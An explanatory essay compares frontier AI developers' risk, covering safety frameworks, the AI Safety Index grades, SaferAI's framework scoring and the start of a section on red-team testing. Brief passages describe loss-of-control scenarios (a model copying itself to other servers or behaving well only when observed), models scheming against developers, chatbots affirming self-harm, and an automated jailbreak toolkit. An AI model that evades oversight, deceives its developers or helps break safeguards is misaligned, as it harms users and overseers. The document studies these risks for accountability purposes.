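# Comparing the Risks Posed by Frontier AI Developers, and Avoiding Bias in Judging Them

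## What it means to compare the risk of AI developers

Comparing the risk of AI developers means estimating how much harm each company that trains frontier AI models could cause, then comparing those estimates. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies, often called "labs", train nearly all of them. Regulators make this comparison when they decide which companies to watch most closely, journalists when they call one company more careless than another, and engineers when they choose an employer.

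A developer's *risk profile* is the set of harms it could cause, with the likelihood and severity of each, given its models, safeguards and conduct. A *safety practice* is something a developer does, or commits to do, to reduce risk. The two are easy to confuse, but a company can have both excellent safety practices and an alarming risk profile.

### The developers usually compared

For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, had experts grade nine AI developers. The same names recur in most comparisons. The Institute chose them by their April 2026 standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of models, and by their continued investment. It also required at least one developer each from North America, Europe and Asia, so the nine are not simply the most capable.

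Throughout this comparison, it matters whether a developer releases its *model weights*, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was still private then, though its president said he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls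 it. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The three developers trade places at or near the top of most capability rankings. None of them releases the weights of its strongest models, though OpenAI and Google have released the weights of some smaller models.

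Meta, the publicly traded company that owns Facebook, has released the weights of many of its models, including the Llama family. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, has released the weights of some older ones. It is part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, five months before Anthropic (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Meta and xAI usually rank just behind the leading three developers. Mistral, a private French company and the strongest developer in Europe, ranks further back and releases the weights of many of its models.

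The remaining three are Chinese, and all release weights freely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of the company before it first raised outside money in 2026. He kept control by having most investors buy into a partnership that he manages, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Alibaba, the listed commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI and listed in Hong Kong, makes the GLM models. The Chinese developers trail the American leaders in capability but supply many of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute selected companies for its Index, but the Institute kept it in for its sustained investment.

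Some of the nine companies are also financially linked. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offering price, so Google profits when one of Google DeepMind's main rivals does well.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the evidence about developers comes from two kinds of document. One is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. The nonprofit METR first proposed such policies in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

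Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The developer starts with *threat models*, which are plausible ways an AI model could lead to a catastrophe, such as a chatbot helping a novice build a biological weapon. For each one, it sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the danger would become severe. It then tests its models against these thresholds before release, and often during training, and tries to draw out everything a model can do so as not to underestimate it. When a model comes close to a threshold, the developer must have security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the weights and measures that keep users from accessing the dangerous capability. If these protections aren't ready, it holds back the release or, in stricter frameworks, stops development.

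OpenAI's version has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then commits to having safeguards in place during development too.

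Five of the nine developers had frameworks in METR's survey, and they did not all watch for the same things.

| Developer | Framework | Threats covered, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
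| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including weapons and cyber; loss of control |

METR found conditions for halting *deployment* in all five policies, and conditions for halting *development* in all but xAI's. Such findings quickly become outdated. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, including five in the 3.x series that began in February 2026. A claim about what a developer "has committed to" therefore means little without a version number. The documents are also no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers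 to publish a framework and comply with it.

Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, launched at a 2024 summit in Seoul, in which companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed both among the signatories that had not yet done so. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Chinese developers are still bound by national law even without a published framework, and the Institute gave its reviewers a guide to that law so that they would not treat every missing disclosure as neglect.

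A *system card* (some developers say "model card") is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and safeguards. The developer makes a general promise in its framework, and readers look in the system card for how it kept that promise for that model. The developer writes both documents. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

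### Four questions that people confuse

"Which developer is the safest?" can mean at least four things:

1. How good are the developer's safety practices?
2. How dangerous are its present models?
3. How much risk does it add to the world?
4. How far can others trust it later?

The answers can point in opposite directions. In the July 2026 Index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade for its practices. The same document describes Anthropic's Mythos model as having found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks on them without human guidance. Both can be true because the grade doesn't measure what a model can do. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later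 applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The officials were judging what the models could do, not which company had the better safety framework.

The question about added risk is harder, and no system card can settle it, because the answer depends on how the world with this developer differs from the world without it. If a company closed tomorrow, its engineers, investors and customers might go to a competitor with weaker safeguards, in which case the company had been lowering the total risk. Or its closure might reduce the money and urgency in the race, so that everyone else slowed down a little. Developers who say that somebody careful ought to be at the frontier assume the first outcome, and their critics assume the second.

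Whether a developer can be trusted over time depends as much on who controls it and what their incentives are as on how it behaves now. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, the foundation that controls OpenAI and Liang's partnership at DeepSeek each give particular people power over decisions, and an outsider has to ask what those people would do if caution hurt the business. The OpenAI Foundation has a mission to serve humanity, but it also gains when the business grows, since its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic's co-founders, who hold a majority of the votes there, also own shares. Developers can change their practices too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have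 all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

### The harms a risk profile covers

*Misuse* is harm that people do with a model's help. Safety frameworks usually cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some also cover large-scale manipulation, for instance of an election.

*Loss of control* is harm from a model that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A model might copy itself to other servers and keep itself running, or behave well when observed while secretly pursuing other aims.

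*Theft* of a model's weights lets someone else run the model without the safeguards that depend on the developer running it, such as monitoring of users. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include commitments on securing weights, but outsiders can seldom tell how well companies keep these commitments. The Future of Life Institute leaves investment in protecting weights out of its assessment because companies rarely disclose it.

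*Concentration of power* is the risk that the technology works as intended but leaves too much power in the hands of a company, a government or a few individuals. Anthropic's filing to investors lists "authoritarian abuse" as one of four categories of AI risk, alongside misuse, loss of control and economic disruption, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of a "broad distribution of power" as part of the company's next phase, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. Both companies were seeking or preparing to seek investors at the time, and neither statement is evidence of how power will be distributed. Military work falls partly under this heading and partly under misuse. The Future of Life Institute added it to the Index in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind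 and Meta had gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications.

*Present harms to users* are already the subject of lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides. The Institute scores present harms mainly on standard safety tests and documented incidents, and it warns that these probably understate the extent of the harm. Some harms, such as psychological dependence and damage to education, are difficult to measure or to trace to one company.

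*Pressure on rivals to hurry* causes harm through other companies, because a developer that releases a stronger model gives every competitor a reason to shorten its testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a slowdown or pause in some form. But the Institute notes that they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms, so each treats the others' speed as a reason for its own.

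### A simple decomposition

A rough formula keeps the parts of the problem separate:

R = H × p + E

R is the risk a developer adds. H is the hazard of its capabilities, meaning the harm that would follow if its safeguards failed, measured on some common scale. The probability p is the chance that those safeguards fail within a given period, such as a year. E is the developer's effect on other developers, positive if it makes them more dangerous and negative if it makes them safer.

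Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and E is left out for now. Developer A has very capable models, with a hazard of 100, and strong safeguards that fail with a probability of 1%, so its risk is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. Developer B has weaker models, with a hazard of 10, and poorer safeguards that fail with a probability of 5%, so its risk is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A's safeguards are one-fifth as likely to fail as B's, but its risk is twice as high because its hazard is ten times as high. A's risk would be lower than B's only if its failure probability were below 0.5%.

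With E included again, A's total rises to 1.3 if its releases lead rivals to cut their testing and this adds 0.3 to the risk those rivals pose. If rivals instead copy A's safeguards and their combined risk falls by 0.7, A's total drops to 0.3 and it becomes the safer of the two. The order of the two companies then depends on E, the hardest term to observe.

The four questions fit the formula fairly well. Good practices mostly lower p. The danger of present models is H × p, added risk is R, and trust is a forecast of how H, p and E will change.

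The formula oversimplifies in at least two ways. H and p are not independent, since a more capable model may get around safeguards that held a weaker one. Nobody knows p with any precision for failures that have not yet happened. If A's true p is anywhere between 0.2% and 5%, its risk is between 0.2 and 5. B's risk of 0.5 falls inside that range, so an analyst could not tell from these numbers which company was riskier.

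### Why a ranking depends on weights

The example also treated harm as one quantity, but a risk profile includes several kinds of harm, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. A second version of the example keeps A and B as they were, leaves out E, treats the figures above as covering catastrophic misuse alone, and adds invented figures for present harms to users.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
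|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Present harms to users | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total, equal weights | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Total, present harms counted double | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Developer A is riskier if an analyst gives present harms and catastrophic misuse equal weight, but B is riskier if present harms count for more than 1.25 times as much. The analyst can't determine the right weights by measuring either company. The weights would stop mattering only if one developer did better on every harm.

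Published comparisons also contain weights, even when they do not state them. The Future of Life Institute averages six domains equally, so preparation for existential risk counts as much as present harms, but reviewers weigh the items within each domain as they see fit. Leaving an item out, as the Institute had to do with investment in securing model weights, gives it a weight of zero.

A judge's sympathies can influence such choices. An *ingroup* is a group the judge identifies with, such as an employer, a circle of colleagues or a school of thought about AI, and an *outgroup* is one the judge sees as rival or alien.

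People who compare developers for a living take three main positions. Some grade companies on their published practices, because documents are the easiest evidence to get for every company. Others think outsiders can learn too little from documents, and want them to test the models and inspect the companies from inside. Still others argue that the leading developers are under the same pressure to compete for money, customers and talent, and so differ less than their reputations suggest. They also disagree about how much group loyalty distorts judgement, whether independent ratings agree with one another, and whether a developer's promises and past incidents predict the risk it will pose.

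## The case for grading published safety practices

Anyone who compares AI developers informally can set one company's best habit against another's worst. A *scorecard*, a published rating of several developers against one set of criteria, makes this harder because the grader must answer the same questions about every company and show the answers. A reader who dislikes the result can then dispute a particular answer. An *indicator* is one item on which a scorecard judges a developer.

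The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made an early argument for grading in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. AI companies were giving safety frameworks a central role in handling unacceptable risks, so governments, academics and civil society needed a way to judge them. The rubric had seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but its designers did not apply it to any company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later scored twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and they explain why they think public grading helps.

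Supporters of grading argue partly that one company's practices show others what is feasible. A company that has not published detailed capability thresholds or hired outside auditors can call these steps impractical or premature, but that excuse is much weaker once a competitor has taken them. Employees who want their own company to improve then also have a text to copy. A company can also see from detailed grades exactly which criteria it failed, while general advice would leave it unsure what to prioritize.

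Grades can also affect developers' reputations. Developers compete for researchers and want good relations with regulators, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation that affects either. Letter grades are also easy to report. When the Future of Life Institute released its AI Safety Index in July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the top grades and named the three companies that had failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the results to business readers as a question about the vendors they buy from.

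The case for grading frameworks is stronger now that they have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that has said only that it "may consider" pausing development can hardly violate that statement. A grader who marks down such language identifies in advance the promises that a regulator would struggle to enforce.

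There is less evidence that grades change what companies do. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it "a win for transparency" that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* claims that its framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within months. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, and even if it is true, the two companies were responding to a competitor's published policy, not a grade.

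### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute issues about twice a year, is the broadest of the current scorecards. The fourth edition, dated Summer 2026, followed one in December 2025 and was still the latest in early December 2026. It uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect anything companies did after that date.

Grading begins with 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute kept 35 from the previous edition so that readers could follow a company over time, and added two on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use.

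| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release; rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on standard safety benchmarks; user privacy; response to serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
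| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities; safety research; monitoring of models in internal use |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions for deployed models; incident reporting; positions on regulation |

The Institute's staff then gathered evidence on the nine companies from system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results and reports from news organisations they judged credible. They preferred primary documents where they could get them. On 20 April 2026 they also sent each company a survey about matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers and how they use models internally before release. This edition's survey asked companies to describe their financial and governance ties with each outside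 tester, since a tester who depends on a developer for income is less independent. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets that used the same indicators for every company. They also included relevant provisions of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers could use these as context, but the Institute did not tell them to grade companies on legal compliance.

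Seven outside experts graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The Future of Life Institute says it chose them for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest. Each reviewer graded the domains that suited their expertise. The standards were absolute, so all nine companies could have earned an A. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

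The Institute converts letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with plus and minus grades about 0.3 above or below. A company's score in each domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, so grades of B, C+ and C would give (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.43. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

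Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, yet each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weights a domain's indicators equally, one existential safety indicator is worth about 4.2% of the overall score and one information sharing indicator about 1.7%. Nobody outside the panel can tell how far the reviewers departed from equal weighting, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

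Some indicators are also more contestable than others. Publishing dangerous-capability test results is plainly a safety practice, but another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A developer might oppose such a ban and still be careful, so this indicator measures agreement with a policy position. However, it is one of ten in its domain and can't have changed any company's grade much.

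### The Summer 2026 grades

The top score was 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, and three of the nine companies failed.

| Developer | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
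| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores deserve more attention than the letters. The overall letters are consistent with rounding down, so Anthropic got a C+ although its 2.66 is only 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff. (The Institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place.) The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful. The drop of nearly 0.7 from Google DeepMind to Meta is much larger and appears, to varying degrees, in every domain.

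The top three companies differ little in risk assessment. OpenAI came first because reviewers thought its tests covered the widest range of risks and it worked with a variety of outside testers, although the letter grades don't show its lead. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for models that scheme against their developers. All nine companies lacked *human uplift trials* for the models in question. In such a trial, researchers give some participants access to a model and others none, then measure how much better the first group does at a dangerous task. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests.

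Anthropic's lead is widest in governance, where it received a B and no other developer scored above a C. The industry scored lowest on existential safety. Reviewers put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the others for their research and their support of outside researchers, but found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for keeping very advanced systems under control. The Index reports the panel's view that no developer was ready for such systems.

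The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. Whether a company follows a practice because of law or conviction may not matter for judging its current practices, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the company would do if the law changed.

Comparing editions gives a rough test of whether grading improves behaviour. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score has risen since December, from 1.10 to 1.32. The other seven scores fell, according to Future of Life Institute figures, though Anthropic's fell by just 0.01. Two new indicators on harms and a new panel member make the comparison imperfect, and scores might have fallen further without public grading.

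### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI grades fewer documents in far more detail. Its first rating system used everything companies published and gave them marks out of five. None came near the "strong" range above four, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to safety frameworks. They argue that a framework states what a company will keep doing, while a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. Grading everything would also favour companies that publish a lot.

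They assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one as promised at the Seoul summit. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, G42 of Abu Dhabi, Naver of South Korea and the American start-up Magic. The other four companies in the AI Safety Index are absent because they had no framework to score.

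The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored twelve companies on every criterion and published each of the 780 scores with quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words.

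A score can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. They score firm promises above discretionary ones, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". They average the scores, giving more weight to criteria they think more important. One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, a second initially scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

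Each criterion has a checklist. To do well on the first criterion about *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company is willing to accept, a framework must clearly state a tolerance for every kind of risk it covers. The company might express this tolerance as a number of deaths for biological weapons and as economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario in words. Most companies instead use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what qualifies, and every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerances in terms that outsiders could check.

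On external audit (criterion 4.3.2), the researchers gave different scores to differently worded commitments. G42 got 90% for promising "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", plus expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic got 75% because it promised an outside review roughly every year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI got 50% because it required outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards but did not promise an audit of its risk assessments or its compliance with the framework. Cohere got 25% for having outsiders try to break into its systems. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each got 10% for mentioning outside expertise without committing to an audit.

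A careful reader could rate OpenAI above Anthropic here. OpenAI's outside testers would find out whether some safeguards hold, which may be worth more than confirming that staff completed the required steps. Stelling and colleagues print the wording behind the score, so the reader can change the score and recalculate the total. A change of 25 points on one criterion of average weight moves a company's total by about 0.4 points.

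The totals are low. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that three changes of that size could reverse them.

| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
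| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The other six companies scored between 18% (Amazon and Microsoft) and 8% (Cohere). The researchers caution that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. Their scoring of it may be fair, but G42 knew more than its competitors about what these graders look for.

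The criteria describe practices that other industries have had decades to develop, and the researchers call them aspirational, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company does a third of what it should. The common gaps are more useful findings. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and the rest scored no more than 10%. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score on measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

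These figures describe particular versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which predates the 3.x series. Anyone who wants a current score can find it in SaferAI's public ratings, last updated in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, but would need to check which version of the framework it covers.

### The peer ceiling

The best support for the feasibility argument is what Stelling and colleagues call the *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. They calculate it by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights.

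Suppose there are only two criteria, equally weighted. One company scores 75% and 10%, for an average of 42.5%, and another scores 25% and 50%, for an average of 37.5%. The peer ceiling is the average of the best score on each criterion, 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%. Either company could reach it by copying the other's practices on the criterion where it scores lower.

The real peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is largest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can borrow risk committees, audit departments and independent risk officers from banking or aviation, so the researchers suggest that most developers have not adopted existing methods. The ceiling for analysing and evaluating risk is only 39%. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to do parts of that work well, in which case even a willing company would have little to copy.

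On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest. The leading developers may have something to learn from the smaller ones. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal, because it does not expect to have to act on the promise soon. The researchers mention both possibilities and cannot decide between them from the documents.

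The ceiling also has a statistical weakness. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so adding companies to the sample could only raise it or leave it unchanged. Grading errors are also more likely to raise it than lower it, so the 54% figure is probably somewhat too high. Even so, the median of 18% is far below it, and a developer that calls annual outside audits impossible has to explain why G42 and Anthropic have both promised some form of them.

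The peer ceiling shows that companies can *write* these commitments. It would take a different kind of evidence to show that one company could carry them all out together, or that doing so would reduce risk by a given amount.

### AI Lab Watch

On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman rates how well leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks. He considers system cards and safety research as well as frameworks, so his ratings cover more than SaferAI's study. Like SaferAI, he gives scores as percentages. In the scores that Stelling and colleagues cite, Google DeepMind had 20% and Meta 5%, whereas the two were almost level in SaferAI's study.

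According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and the companion site two weeks earlier. The ratings leave out the frameworks, models and incidents of 2026, so anyone who quotes them now should give their date. A scorecard goes out of date quickly when nine companies keep revising their policies, and keeping it current takes a lot of work.

It still influences the AI Safety Index. For the existential safety domain, the Institute uses Stein-Perlman's record of companies' safety research and adds newer work and missing companies. For the safety frameworks domain, it uses indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence. The Institute's reviewers set their own grades, but the three scorecards are not fully independent.

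### The objection that documents are not practice

All these methods depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A developer with a skilled policy team could publish an excellent framework and ignore it, while another could protect its models well and say little. If this happens often, a scorecard measures how well a company writes about safety. One of the Institute's own reviewers worried about companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks were marginal, and a company could use a good grade to do this.

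The graders accept much of this. The Future of Life Institute, which accepts official reports without verifying them, says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It warns that it may undervalue a company's safety culture because it focuses on what outsiders can document. It also calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

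Stelling and colleagues concede that their method may underrate companies with strong internal practices and short documents, and overrate those with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A developer can therefore earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, or for committing to an audit even if the auditor it hires lacks the expertise or independence to find problems.

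The researchers mainly answer that they chose criteria for practices that companies *ought* to document publicly. If a company keeps good procedures to itself, outsiders can't hold it to them and may not notice if it drops them. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. Some companies may fear that detailed promises expose them to lawsuits. The researchers reply that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

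That answer works well for judging whether outsiders can hold a developer to its word, but less well for estimating how likely the developer is to cause a disaster. That likelihood depends on how well the developer's safeguards work, including any it keeps secret, and not on public promises it doesn't keep. Someone using SaferAI's figures to estimate the failure probability *p* in the formula R = H × p + E would also have to assume that companies with better frameworks have safeguards that fail less often. The researchers state this assumption when they discuss how much safer the industry might become by approaching the peer ceiling, but they do not test it.

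The AI Safety Index is less vulnerable to this objection because documents are only part of its evidence. Its current harms domain includes outside benchmark results and serious incidents. xAI failed in that domain after reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images, including of children. In governance, the Institute considers a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its treatment of employees who spoke up. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, for instance, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee and for other cases of suppressed dissent. News reports and court cases can show where a company's conduct falls short of its promises, but only if journalists have investigated the company or someone has sued it.

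The survey can also bring out facts that companies would not otherwise publish, but companies that answer risk criticism. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Developers that disclosed nothing on the subject avoided that criticism, although they may have lost marks in other ways for their silence.

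Mistral raised a different complaint when it came last. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company said that the Institute's criteria did not suit its approach to developing models. The complaint has some force, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which a company that releases its weights can hardly do. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek release their weights too, and all three scored higher. Releasing weights also does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers or answering a survey. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

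A buyer or regulator can still use these grades, mainly as a record of what each company has committed to, what it has disclosed and where a competitor has promised more. As eWeek points out, the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Stelling and colleagues add that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's safeguards are stronger or weaker than its documents suggest.

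## The case for testing models and inspecting companies from inside

A safety framework describes what a developer intends to do about a dangerous model, but people who prefer testing want to know what the model does. If a stranger can persuade a chatbot to help with a biological weapon, the wording of the developer's capability thresholds won't stop them. A policy team can also improve a framework by rewriting it, while improving a test result usually requires changing the model or its safeguards.

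A tester can also put the same requests to every model, so the results do not depend on the skill of each company's policy staff. Developers tend to describe their safeguards in their own terms and to compare a new model with its predecessor, so readers learn whether it has improved but not how it compares with a competitor's.

Inspection from inside covers more than outside testing, because developers use their most capable models internally before outsiders can get access to them. An inspector with access can test those models, read their *chain of thought* (the working text a model produces before it answers), question staff and try to get round the company's monitoring. Inspectors sometimes disagree with the company. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems that automate AI research, and decided that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.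 For instance, METR thought that Anthropic's survey on the use of its model provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Someone grading the report on its contents might have given Anthropic credit just for including a survey.

### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four developers' models with identical attacks and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). The researchers broke known *jailbreaks* (techniques that get past a model's safeguards) into their components, built a toolkit that recombines these automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

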